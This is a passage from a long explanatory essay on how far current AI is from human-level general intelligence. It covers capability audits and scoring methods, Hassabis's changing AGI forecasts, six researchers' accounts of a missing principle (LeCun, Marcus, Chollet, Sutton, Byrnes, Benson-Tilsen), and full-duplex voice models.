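The memory row is harder to update because the answer depends on what a grader allows. Forrester says that what Astra learned during the test "dies with the run". Yet many of the tasks in this row are modest, such as recalling an address the user mentioned earlier in the day, summarising the end of a story from yesterday, and formatting a balance sheet to a standard the user explained earlier in the week. A model with frozen weights and a good set of searchable notes could do all of these. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the general point that whoever applies the definition still chooses the conditions for memory tests.

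If notes count toward the storage score, much of the one breakthrough in the audit becomes an engineering task. *Continual Learning* argues that this would not solve the deeper problem. Researchers long ago built networks that could write facts to an external memory and read them back, and a system that did this well would make real progress on the storage score. But continual learning also means improving through experience, so the score could reach 100% while the system still lacked part of what people mean by learning on the job.

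### Equal weights and a hidden zero

Hendrycks and colleagues gave each ability a weight of one tenth to reward breadth. They acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable, and the theory of human intelligence doesn't require equal ones.

The choice of abilities affects the result more than small changes in weight do. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, one standard version of the theory lists 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as touch and coordination. If all 16 counted equally and GPT-5 scored nothing on those six, its total would be about 36%. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability, so a system with perfect reasoning and no body could score at most 50%. By comparison, doubling the weight of memory storage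 would lower GPT-5's score from 57% to about 52%.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to averaging itself. An average lets excellent mathematics make up for having no memory, whereas in people and in machines the weakest part often limits the whole. Fourati proposes a family of averages that penalise uneven scores:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Each s is the score for one ability, and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, so a system that scores 100 on one ability and 0 on another gets 50. With p = ½, the same system gets 25, and as p approaches zero, its score approaches zero. A system that scores 50 on both abilities gets 50 for every value of p.

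Fourati averages the results for all values of p between −1 and 1. GPT-5 then gets 24% and GPT-4 gets 7%. (The calculation starts from 58% for GPT-5, one point above the figure Hendrycks and colleagues now give.)

The exact size of the drop means little. When p is zero or less, the formula breaks down if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks. At p = 0, where the formula becomes the geometric mean, this gives GPT-5 a score of 16%. Replacing each zero with a hundredth of full marks would give about 39%. Fourati also argues that 24% is realistic because GPT-5 scored only 10% to 18%, depending on the version, on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2. That comparison is weaker now that Astra has nearly solved the next test in the series, even though what it learns there disappears when the run ends.

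Still, Fourati is right that a single total hides the most important fact about GPT-5, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the full profile beside it. The total hardly matters to the question of engineering or discovery, because Khoja and Hiscott would find the same single row that needs a breakthrough however the rows were weighted. Their predicted number of advances depends on whether they classified each row correctly and whether the list is complete.

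### Hassabis's list and his changing forecast

Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, so he has inside knowledge and a commercial interest. At Davos in January 2026, Kahn reports, he said that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI and that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs". His standard for AGI is high, requiring every cognitive capability that people have, including the creativity of the best scientists and artists. He therefore said AI needs more than better memory, learning, reasoning and planning. It can prove existing conjectures, he said, but it must also come up with important new ones, which is much harder.

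Hassabis's predicted timeline for AGI became much shorter during 2026. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that he said in October he was "updating nearer and nearer", and warns that news outlets disagree about his earlier figures. Putting the statements in date order resolves part of the disagreement. The April and June statements come from *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), an article by the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper).

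| When Hassabis spoke | His forecast for AGI | Years this implies |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Probably three to five years | 2028 to 2030 |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years | 2031 to 2036 |
| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By 2031 |
| June 2026 | Three to five years, give or take one | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028 to 2029 |

The first row shows that the January 2026 forecast was the unusual one, since by October he had returned to roughly the dates he gave in early 2025. With that row included, his forecasts look less like a steady response to new evidence than the 2026 figures do alone, though he may have been answering slightly different questions each time.

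It is also unclear which item on his list had become easier. 澎湃新闻 links the October forecast partly to progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company he also runs, but better drug design is not one of the gaps he named. In April he had called computing power, an engineering constraint, the biggest bottleneck. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026) says he still thinks AGI must differ from current models in thinking consistently and having original ideas. He has proposed testing for original ideas by asking whether a system could derive general relativity from what physicists knew in 1911.

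### Karpathy and Sutskever

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, accepts much the same list but expects the work to take far longer. In October 2025 he told Patel that AGI was about a decade away and, according to Khoja and Hiscott, doubted the "over-predictions in the industry". He said the missing pieces included continual learning, computer use and the handling of images and sound, and thought all of them solvable but difficult. Khoja and Hiscott published their much shorter forecast a few days later, partly in reply. Computer use has since improved a great deal, as Astra's results show. This supports Karpathy's view that it was solvable, but suggests that a decade was too long for that item.

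Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, thinks the missing idea is more fundamental. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, summarises what he told Patel in November 2025. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said more data, larger models and more computing power would still bring improvements, but probably no more leaps like those of the previous decade, so the field was returning to an age of research. His main complaint was that models generalise far worse than people do. He expected systems that learn as people do to arrive in five to 20 years, and believed neural networks could achieve this.

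When Patel asked how, Sutskever said he had many opinions but could not discuss them freely. That makes his position hard to classify by the plan test. If he has a workable plan, the gap is smaller than it looks from outside, but if he has only a promising direction, it is still conceptual. His company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), was founded on the bet that research matters more than frequent product launches, but it also needs large computers. In July 2026, SiliconANGLE reported on SSI's arrangement with Nvidia in *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform*.

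Signs of a first product from SSI appeared in late August. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the company's funding at $7 billion. A Hebrew article in the same paper, *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה* by גלעד (2026), said that the product was meant to overcome the memory limits of existing models and let them adapt to each user in real time. Khoja and Hiscott say a breakthrough is needed in this area. 机器之心 adds that Martin Casado, a partner at one of SSI's investors, had announced that he had access to an unnamed model, which he called the year's most important release. Andrew Curran, who writes about AI, passed on a rumour that a laboratory outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning. Curran described his information as unverified, and an investor has reasons to be enthusiastic, so neither remark shows that anyone has made the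 breakthrough Khoja and Hiscott describe.

### Counting advances before anyone has made them

Hassabis named at least five gaps but said at most two breakthroughs were needed. He must therefore expect one advance to close several gaps, or ordinary work to close some of them, but he did not explain how he reached that number. Khoja and Hiscott do have a method, which is to list the abilities human-level AI requires, find where current systems fall short and decide what is needed to fix each shortfall.

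Someone applying their method in 2023 might have predicted four missing breakthroughs, because GPT-4 scored zero on reasoning, vision, hearing and memory storage. By 2025, reasoning had risen to 7 points, largely because of reasoning models, which Khoja and Hiscott count as a standard breakthrough. Vision and hearing had risen to 4 and 6 points after developers trained models on images and sound, which was mostly engineering. Only memory storage was still at zero. A zero is therefore a poor guide to the size of the missing advance. *Continual Learning* argues that nobody can forecast AGI with confidence because an ability stuck at zero has no trend to extend. It is right that there is no trend, but the other three abilities had none in 2023 either, and they improved within about two years.

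Uncertainty about the other rows also adds up. Khoja and Hiscott assign six areas to business-as-usual research. If they are 90% sure about each, and the areas are independent, the chance that none of the six needs a breakthrough is about 53% (0.9⁶), and the chance that exactly one does is about 35%. Including the breakthrough in memory, there is about an 89% chance that the total is one or two. "One or two" is therefore a reasonable summary of their audit if 90% is about right. If they should be only 70% sure about each area, the chance of a total of one or two falls to about 42%. Nobody has measured how often such judgments are correct, and a single cause, such as poor vision, could make several of them wrong at once.

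The list may also be incomplete. The theory behind it comes from differences between people. If every healthy adult has an ability to about the same degree, tests will show little variation in it, and psychologists will have no statistical reason to include it in the theory. Machines could lack such an ability. Learning from few examples, one of Hassabis's gaps, has no row of its own in the audit, and neither does producing important scientific conjectures, so a system could fill every row and still need the advance he considers hardest.

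Researchers also have no agreed definition of a single advance. The reasoning models could count as one breakthrough or as several smaller ones in training, grading and computing. Researchers usually decide which ideas belonged together only after seeing what worked. Altman's "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs" and Hassabis's "one or two" could turn out to describe the same few years of work.

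## The case that a basic principle is missing

Hassabis, Altman, and Khoja and Hiscott all expect the missing advances to fit into systems built around today's large neural networks. Other researchers think the LLM is the wrong thing to build around. They agree that more data and computing power will keep improving what these models already do, but they believe the models will still lack something every human learner has. Most of them are predicting a paradigm shift on Khoja and Hiscott's scale. Six of them have each described a different missing principle in enough detail to examine.

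### Predicting what matters and ignoring the rest

Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years before he left to found AMI Labs, which raised a reported $1 billion (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He accepts that LLMs are useful. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that predicting the next word works well in programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that most information in the real world is much harder to predict (凤凰网, 2026, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*). He noted that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

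Dawid and LeCun (2023) give the technical reason in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*. A language model can express uncertainty about the next word by assigning a probability to every word in its finite vocabulary. Nobody can do this for the next frame of a video, because even a picture of 256 by 256 pixels contains nearly 200,000 colour values, and there are too many possible pictures to assign each one a probability. A network trained instead to give a single best guess learns to produce a blurry average of all the likely futures.

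A network that has to predict every pixel of a video must try to predict even details that are unpredictable and unimportant. If the video shows someone turning on the water to a cracked pump, for example, the network must try to predict where each drop that sprays from the crack will land. Nobody can predict that, and nobody needs to in order to decide to send the pump back.

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a summary of the next frame instead of the frame itself. In the version for planning actions, training works like this:

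1. A neural network called the encoder turns the current frame into a list of numbers, z, known as its representation.
2. A second network, the predictor, takes z and the action that someone is about to perform, and estimates the representation of the next frame, ẑ′.
3. The encoder turns the real next frame into its own representation, z′.
4. The training procedure measures the distance between ẑ′ and z′ and adjusts both networks to reduce it. Since the penalty does not involve pixels, the encoder can leave out details that nobody could predict.
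5. An extra penalty rules out a useless solution. Without it, the encoder could give every picture the same list of numbers, and every prediction would then be perfect and worthless. Researchers call this representation collapse.

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a paper LeCun co-wrote, reduce this to two terms:

Loss = ‖ẑ′ − z′‖² + λR

The first term is the prediction error. The second, R, measures how far the representations of many frames depart from a bell-shaped distribution in every direction, so it is large when the representations are all the same. λ sets the strength of this penalty and is the only setting that needs real tuning. The model has just 15 million weights and trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours.

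A trained JEPA can plan by using its predictor to simulate actions. The system encodes a picture of the goal, such as a cup on a table. It then considers many sequences of actions, chooses the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal, performs the first action, observes the result and repeats. For *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video and then a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. In two laboratories that did not appear in those recordings, robot arms picked up and placed a cup in 80% of trials and a box in 65%. A model trained to imitate demonstrations succeeded in 15% of trials with the cup and 10% with the box. But the team ran only 20 trials for each object, and had to give the arms pictures of intermediate goals and try several camera positions to find one that worked.

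LeCun proposes stacking JEPAs to make longer plans. A lower level would predict the next moment in detail, such as how the pump will tip as a hand lifts it. A higher level would predict further ahead in less detail, for example that the pump will reach the supplier by Friday. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, his full design has six modules. One of them computes a cost that plays the role of needs such as hunger or pain, and the system acts to keep it low.

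LeCun predicts that the next breakthrough will come from systems like these, not from LLMs. In a public debate with him, Google DeepMind physicist Adam Brown argued that scaling current language models can keep making them more capable, The Decoder reports. An LLM's token-by-token output does not show how it represents things internally. Between input and output, the network computes many layers of numbers, which could become abstract representations of a situation.

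JEPA's encoder keeps whatever helps to predict the next frames, but *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) points out that "predictive abstraction is not the same as actionability". A hairline crack in a dry fitting changes almost nothing from one frame to the next, so the encoder might drop it, even though it is the one detail that matters for deciding whether to return the pump.

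### Do small errors add up?

LeCun's best-known argument against LLMs is mathematical. A model produces one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) called such models "doomed" for this reason. Let e be the probability that any token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The answer is still correct after one token with probability 1 − e, after two tokens with probability (1 − e)², and after n tokens with probability

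P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If each token has an independent 1% chance of making the answer wrong (e = 0.01), an answer of 100 tokens is correct about 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens about once in 23,000 attempts. The chance of a correct answer falls to half after about 0.69/e tokens, so halving the error rate only doubles that length, from 69 tokens to 138. LeCun wrote that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

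The algebra is right, as Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out. The weak points are the assumptions that errors occur independently and that nothing later can undo one. LeCun has said aloud that he was "assuming independence of errors", according to MCnad, in *Are LLMs Really Doomed?*

Error correction breaks both assumptions. Suppose work that is on track goes wrong with probability e at each step, as before. But suppose too that when the work has gone wrong, the model notices and repairs it with probability r at each further step. What happens at one step now depends on what went wrong earlier, so the steps are no longer independent. The chance that the work is on track after n steps becomes

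P(n) = r/(r + e) + [e/(r + e)] × (1 − e − r)^n

The second term soon vanishes, so the chance settles at r/(r + e) however long the task is. The table uses e = 0.01 and an illustrative r = 0.1. The last column assumes that one error in 20 is permanent.

| Steps | No repair | Repair always possible | One error in 20 permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 91% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 91% | 58% |
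| 10,000 | Practically zero | 91% | 1% |

So exponential decay returns if even a few errors are permanent, though the decay is much slower. The rate of errors that the system never notices or cannot fix limits long tasks much more than the overall error rate does.

The right value of r depends on the work. A programming agent can run its code, read the error message and try again, so it can find many of its own mistakes. A model that misjudges a supplier's mood gets no similar feedback. An uncorrected mistake can also make later ones more likely, because it stays in the text the model reads. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes this effect with a formula in which the failure rate grows at every step, but does not fit it to data. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a decline in quality for long outputs, but assumes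 that later tokens never undo an error, which is the point in dispute.

In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) dispute another part of the formula, its single error rate for all tokens. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend strongly on distant context. If only those tokens carried a 1% risk of error, a 1,000-token answer would be correct about 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token carried that risk. The improvement lasts only if the number of these tokens grows more slowly than the text. They think it does, but acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their model on one benchmark.

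Recent progress on software tasks is hard to reconcile with LeCun's conclusion. GPT-4's 50% time horizon was about four minutes, and recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, roughly 600 times as long. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the task, then by LeCun's formula the error rate per step must have fallen about 600-fold in under four years. Reasoning models and agents still produce one token at a time, but they have learned to check their work and try again, which the formula leaves out.

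The formula also poorly matches how success declines with task length. With a constant error rate, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 14 and a half hours at 50% success would imply about 4.7 hours at 80%, but wikwiand's table gives just over one hour. Success falls early and then declines much more slowly than an exponential curve. A constant, unrecoverable error rate therefore describes the models poorly. The comparison doesn't prove that they correct their errors, because METR's method of fitting the curve partly produces this shape, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks would too.

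LeCun's own systems have the same weakness. Assran and colleagues found that their model's predictions became less accurate the further ahead it predicted, because errors accumulated. Maes and colleagues describe the same problem and limit it by carrying out only the first few planned actions before observing the world again. A programming agent gets similar feedback when it runs its tests. Compounding errors are therefore a problem for any system that predicts step by step, and feedback is the remedy in both cases. LeCun's stronger argument, about unpredictable detail, does not depend on this formula.

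### Rules that hold for every case

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks lack explicit symbols and rules. A rule such as "copy the input" applies to any input. In a 1998 paper, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. When he tested it on odd numbers, it got the last digit wrong, because training had always adjusted the weights for that digit towards an output of 0. A person who saw the same examples would usually infer the general rule.

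Modern models are far better at this than the networks of 1998, but Marcus thinks they have the same fault on a larger scale. He argues that more data widens the range of cases a model handles well but gives it no rule to apply beyond that range, so he predicts that strange mistakes will keep turning up in unfamiliar situations. He also argues that scaling's past success doesn't guarantee it will continue to work. In a talk reported in *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we’re to AGI* (Buntz, 2026), he compared scaling laws to Moore's Law, an observed trend in which the number of transistors on a chip doubled repeatedly, and which eventually ended.

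His remedy is a hybrid in which networks recognise patterns and symbolic programs apply rules. He argues that the mind has parts that work in different ways, while LLMs rely on just one of them, predicting sequences. Brockman is betting on the opposite, and told an interviewer that speech, images and text are "all kind of one model" with small adjustments.

Developers already use symbol manipulation, so it is hard to call it a missing principle. An LLM can write a program, which is a set of explicit rules, and run it. A one-line program copies odd numbers as reliably as even ones. Marcus argued in 2025 that models using such tools vindicate him. If he is right, symbols are necessary and the gap is partly an engineering problem, since harnesses already supply them. He can still object that a neural network decides when to write a program and what the program should do, and that these decisions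 remain unreliable on problems unlike those it was trained on.

### Skill and the ability to gain it

François Chollet, a software engineer who created the ARC-AGI tests, thinks the field has been measuring the wrong thing. In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, a definition that Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, also adopts in part. Stripped of its weights and averages, Chollet's formula is roughly

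Intelligence ≈ difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

The top of the fraction measures how different the new situations are from those the learner has met. Suppose two programs reach the same level of skill at an unfamiliar game, one after 50 rounds and the other after 5 million. If they started with the same knowledge, the first is far more intelligent by this definition. Developers can give a program almost any particular skill with enough data, so skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence.

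On this view, scaling gives models more training data, and so more skills, without making them better at gaining new ones. Chollet believes models lack the ability to assemble a new procedure on the spot when a task is unlike anything in memory. He wants neural networks to guide a search through possible programs, narrowing the options so that the search can find an exact solution. He co-founded the company Ndea in 2025 to develop this approach.

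Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is an obvious objection to this argument, because Astra learned the test's new environments efficiently. But Chollet's formula divides by both a learner's prior knowledge and its experience, so Astra's training on an enormous amount of text and practice counts against it under either label. People also start with knowledge, though, from hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and nobody knows how to measure that in the same units as Astra's training.

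The definition may also set a stricter standard than human-level AI requires. An employer hiring someone to take over a supplier dispute cares much more about how quickly she adapts this week than about how much reading it took to prepare her. A system could need a million times more training than a person and still adapt well enough afterwards. Chollet's criticism would then apply mainly to the many situations that training didn't prepare the system for.

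### Learning from the consequences of one's actions

Richard Sutton believes that LLMs learn from the wrong source, because their training text shows what people have said rather than what happens when the model itself acts. In his 2025 interview with Patel, he said that predicting the next token is not a real goal, because the prediction does not change what happens next in the world. He sees intelligence as a lifelong process of pursuing goals, observing the results and adjusting.

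Temporal-difference learning, a method he helped to develop in the 1980s, shows how this can work even when a goal is far away. The learner keeps an estimate, V, of how well things are likely to turn out from its present situation. After each step it updates the estimate:

new V = V + α(r + γV′ − V)

Here r is any reward received at that step, V′ is the estimate for the new situation, γ sets the weight given to later rewards, and α sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the colleague gives the supplier dispute a 50% chance of ending well. She proposes splitting the cost, the supplier's tone softens, and she now puts the chance at 80%. No reward has arrived yet, so r is 0. With γ = 1 and α = 0.1, her estimate for situations like the first one rises from 0.50 to 0.53. She has learned something before the dispute is over, without anyone labeling the right answer for her.

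Sutton argues that scale is not enough, because no dataset contains the details of a particular job, such as a supplier's habits or a hospital's forms. A system has to learn these while doing the work. He predicts that systems that learn from their own experience will overtake those that depend on human text, just as chess programs that relied on search overtook those that relied on human knowledge.

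Companies would reply that they already use reinforcement learning, and that imitation gives it a useful start. A network with random weights would almost never produce a valid proof, so it would receive almost no reward, whereas a network pretrained by imitation succeeds often enough to improve. Sutton's objection still applies in a narrower form, because this learning normally stops before the model is put to work.

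Sutton, who wrote the essay "The Bitter Lesson", has publicly praised Marcus for pointing out the limitations of LLMs. Buntz presents this as a reversal, but it isn't really one, since the essay never singled out LLMs. The essay does count against Marcus's remedy, though, which would build human ideas about thought into machines.

### The brain's learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to help make future AI safe, argued in 2025 that a more powerful kind of learning algorithm has yet to be discovered. Suppose a company wants an AI to run a restaurant. With today's methods, its engineers might collect emails and files from successful restaurants, or build a simulated restaurant for reinforcement learning. Human owners don't prepare like that; they start work and figure things out. Byrnes considers the engineers' approach a laborious workaround for AI's inability to do the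 same, and he doubts that any number of workarounds will ever add up to that ability.

Byrnes's evidence that something better exists is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million similar units, which he believes all run more or less the same learning algorithm. Humans invented farming, science and rockets without any change to the brain's basic design. The instructions for building the brain must fit in the human genome, which holds less than a gigabyte of information, so he concludes that the algorithm must be fairly simple.

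He expects that no LLM system will ever found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. Once someone finds the right algorithm, he thinks, a single gaming graphics card might be enough to train a human-level system from scratch. He hopes this discovery comes late, because he expects such a system to be very hard to control.

The brain does show that a better learner is possible, but two steps in the argument are weaker. A small genome doesn't distinguish the brain from an LLM, whose training algorithm also fits in far less than a gigabyte. The complexity of both comes from what they learn. The hardware estimate is also doubtful. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, and storing even one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of a gaming card. Byrnes's figure can be right only if a computer can do the brain's work with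 a tiny fraction of that storage.

Byrnes also has to explain why nobody has found such a valuable algorithm. He replied that some simple ideas take a long time to find, and cited the Riemann hypothesis, which had stayed open despite a million-dollar prize. A proof made with AI followed in November 2026. His general point stands, but the example now also suggests that AI might help find the missing algorithm. He had expected LLMs to be useful research tools that made no fundamental difference.

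### Where new concepts come from

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, formerly a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, thinks the gap lies in creating new concepts. When a person explains pressure well, we reasonably infer that she could also answer an unusual question about it, because she had to build the concept in her own mind. He thinks this inference fails for LLMs because they can pick up concepts from the writing of people who built them, often gaining only part of the understanding, and still use them convincingly in familiar ways.

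Training on more text therefore gives a model more of humanity's existing concepts, but not the process that created them. Systems trained by reinforcement learning do discover some new structure, as when DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero mastered chess by playing against itself. But Benson-Tilsen suspects that their discoveries are narrow compared with, for example, the concepts of mathematics.

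He uses the inefficiency of LLMs differently from Chollet. He argues mainly that skill gained from so much human data is weak evidence of an ability to produce new ideas, rather than that training on so much data is expensive. He would be very surprised if a model soon matched current ones at language after training on a thousandth as much human text. He expects models to move gradually from short, common tasks with clear feedback to long, unusual ones without it, and he thinks extra computing power only slightly extends the range of tasks they can handle.

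In a written exchange with him, one critic pointed out that learning systems have repeatedly developed more structure than their designers understood, and with fewer new ideas than sceptics expected. A method of continuous training might need little conceptual progress, and brute force might make up for its inefficiency. Others think recombining existing concepts would be enough for most research, including research on better AI.

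His argument is difficult to test because nobody has an agreed way to count new concepts. A difficult proof might contain a new concept, or it might combine known techniques in a new order. Hassabis's proposed test, deriving general relativity from the physics of 1911, comes closer to a usable test because everyone agrees that Einstein needed new concepts. Benson-Tilsen is less certain than his argument might suggest. He thinks it is overconfident to put the chance of AGI by about 2029 at 50%, but he also thinks it is overconfident to put it below 0.05%.

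### Six diagnoses

The table shows how far the remedy in each of the six proposals has been developed and what would count against the view behind it. Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen more or less named their own tests, and the other tests follow from the arguments above.

| Critic | What is missing | State of the remedy | What would count against the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Prediction and planning in an abstract representation | Small systems work, but long plans remain difficult | An LLM-based robot that learns new household jobs within hours |
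| Marcus | Explicit symbols and rules | Harnesses already supply some | A network with no symbolic tools that is reliable far outside its training |
| Chollet | Efficiency in acquiring skills | Guided program search is in development | An LLM that quickly masters many skills unlike anything in its training |
| Sutton | Lifelong learning from experience towards goals | The basic algorithms exist, but not at the breadth of an LLM | A model with frozen weights that keeps improving at a job for months |
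| Byrnes | The brain's learning algorithm | Unknown | An LLM system that builds a billion-dollar company without human help |
| Benson-Tilsen | A process that creates concepts | Unknown | A model as good as today's, trained on a thousandth of the human text |

Some of these proposals conflict. Marcus wants designers to build in structure that Sutton thinks machines should learn for themselves. Sutton puts learning from reward at the centre, but LeCun gives it a minor role because a reward carries only a few bits of information, while a video carries millions. If at most one of the six proposals could be correct, their probabilities would add up to at most 100%, an average of less than 17% each. This is a reason to be cautious about any single remedy, however confidently its author presents it.

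That doesn't make it unlikely that something is missing. Someone who gave each of six competing explanations a 10% chance would still think it 60% likely that one of them was right. The six critics have all watched the same systems fail in similar ways, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent judgments would be. LeCun's teenage driver, Chollet's 50 rounds and Byrnes's restaurant owner all illustrate the complaint that people learn new things from far less experience than AI systems do. Sutskever's complaint about generalisation is closely related. The critics agree much more about this symptom than about its cause, as one would expect if the problem were real and nobody had yet identified the principle behind it.

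Several things could also be missing at once. Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi, holds an extreme version of this view. He lists 23 requirements for general intelligence, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. He argues that progress on one level, such as computation, cannot by itself bring progress on another, so no single advance will be enough. His method has to separate what any intelligence needs from what people happen to have, which is hard when people are the only example. Broader training also recently improved reasoning, vision and hearing within the same two years, which is evidence against treating the requirements as strictly separate.

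A smaller number of connected gaps is more plausible. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* concludes that JEPA's future depends on connecting its predictions to action, value, geometry and memory. Sutton's methods estimate value, and LeCun's full design already has a module that similarly predicts future costs. A system could use LeCun's representations, learn from its own experience as Sutton recommends, and use programs for exact rules, so at least three of the rival principles could be combined in one system.

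The six critics also differ on whether the gap is conceptual in the sense that nobody has the method needed to close it. LeCun believes he has the method and needs time and money to develop it. The tools Marcus asks for are partly in use. Chollet and Sutton know which direction they want to take, but major steps remain unsolved. Only Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen describe a gap that nobody could even begin to write a plan for closing.

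## Whether real-time interaction is a matter of connecting known parts

The opposite extreme from Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen's view is that the parts of a human-level system already exist and only need connecting. Conversation is a good test because its parts have been on sale for years. Software can transcribe speech, LLMs can write replies, and speech generators can read those replies aloud in a convincing voice. If connecting parts were enough, joining these products would produce a machine that talks as people do. Developers did join them, and the result was useful, but it worked more like a walkie-talkie than a telephone, with only one side able to talk at a time.

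### How an assembled voice system works

In its simplest form, an assembled system repeats four steps:

1. A turn detector, a small program or network, monitors the microphone and decides when the user has finished speaking, usually because she has gone silent.
2. A transcriber turns the recording into text.
3. An LLM writes a reply.
4. A speech generator reads the reply aloud.

The original ChatGPT Voice chained a turn detector, a transcriber, an LLM and a speech generator. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) concedes that information could be lost between the models and that replies were slow and stilted. For example, a transcript of the new colleague's first call would contain the delivery date the engineer gave but probably not the hesitation before it. OpenAI's next version, Advanced Voice Mode, kept the turn detector but replaced the last three steps with one model that takes in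 and produces sound directly, so tone of voice could affect the reply.

Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, describe this dilemma from inside OpenAI. A detector that signals the end of a turn too early cuts the user off, and one that signals it too late makes the system sluggish. Waiting for 0.7 seconds of silence delays every reply by 0.7 seconds. Shortening the wait to 0.3 seconds makes the system talk over anyone who pauses for half a second to find a word. No setting is right, because a half-second pause can mean either that the user has finished or that she is thinking. Her last words usually make clear which it is, but the LLM, the only part of the system that could interpret them, hasn't started yet.

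The same design rules out much of what people do in conversation. The system can't interject when the user makes a mistake, because the LLM doesn't run while she is speaking. It can't translate while she talks, because the LLM takes in no new input while it produces a reply. It can't comment on something it sees, because the turn detector responds only to sound. Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models* gives the example of a user who asks such a system to count her push-ups. The system might answer "Sure thing!" and then stay silent because it is waiting for a spoken cue.

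A developer could patch each of these faults by adding a timer, a motion detector or a second program that listens for mistakes, but the parts that decide when to speak would still be much less capable than the LLM they control. *SALMONN-omni* (2025) presents a research model built in response to this problem. It reports that modular systems accumulate errors as these pass from one part to the next, and that they struggle to tell which interruptions matter or to separate the user's voice from the echo of their own.

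### A clock instead of turns

Mira Murati and other former OpenAI researchers founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. In May 2026 the lab previewed TML-Interaction-Small, which has no turn detector. In each 200-millisecond slice, which the lab calls a micro-turn, the model takes in sound, video and text and produces output of the same length, which may be silence. It is full duplex, meaning it can take in and produce signals at the same time.

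Inside the model, the slices of input and output alternate in a single sequence of tokens. The network still predicts what comes next, but now it can also predict silence. If a coworker clicks past an empty field on a shared screen, the picture enters the sequence in the next slice. The model could start asking why a slice or two later, while he is still talking. Whether it does depends on training, as does everything else about its timing.

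Many multimodal systems attach large pretrained encoders to an LLM so that it can use sound and pictures. Thinking Machines uses very small ones. Sound enters as measurements of its energy at different pitches, which pass through one small layer. The system cuts pictures into 40-by-40-pixel patches, and a small network converts each patch. The lab trained these parts from scratch together with the main network, so any detail that helps with timing can influence the whole model. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab ships its first model* points out that small encoders may miss fine visual detail such as text, which would be a serious weakness for someone watching an ordering system.

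A fifth of a second is too short for hard reasoning or a web search, so the interaction model sends such work to a background model, along with the whole conversation. It keeps talking in the meantime and brings in the results when they fit the conversation. On BigBench Audio, a test of reasoning about spoken questions, the interaction model scored 75.7% alone and 96.5% with the background model.

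### Three thousand slices in ten minutes

In a standard transformer, each new token draws on all the earlier ones, so the work grows faster than the length of the conversation. Counting 200-millisecond slices instead of tokens, a call of *n* slices involves about *n*²/2 comparisons. A ten-minute call has 3,000 slices and needs about 4.5 million comparisons, while an hour-long call needs about 162 million. That is 36 times as many comparisons for a call six times as long, with the same deadline for each slice.

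Video makes this worse. Suppose each slice includes one 640-by-480-pixel picture, which would contain 192 patches. Ten minutes would produce 576,000 patches. If every patch took one token, video alone would fill a million-token context window in about 17 minutes. Thinking Machines has not disclosed the size of its context window or its pictures, so these figures only show the scale. The lab acknowledges that very long sessions still need careful context management.

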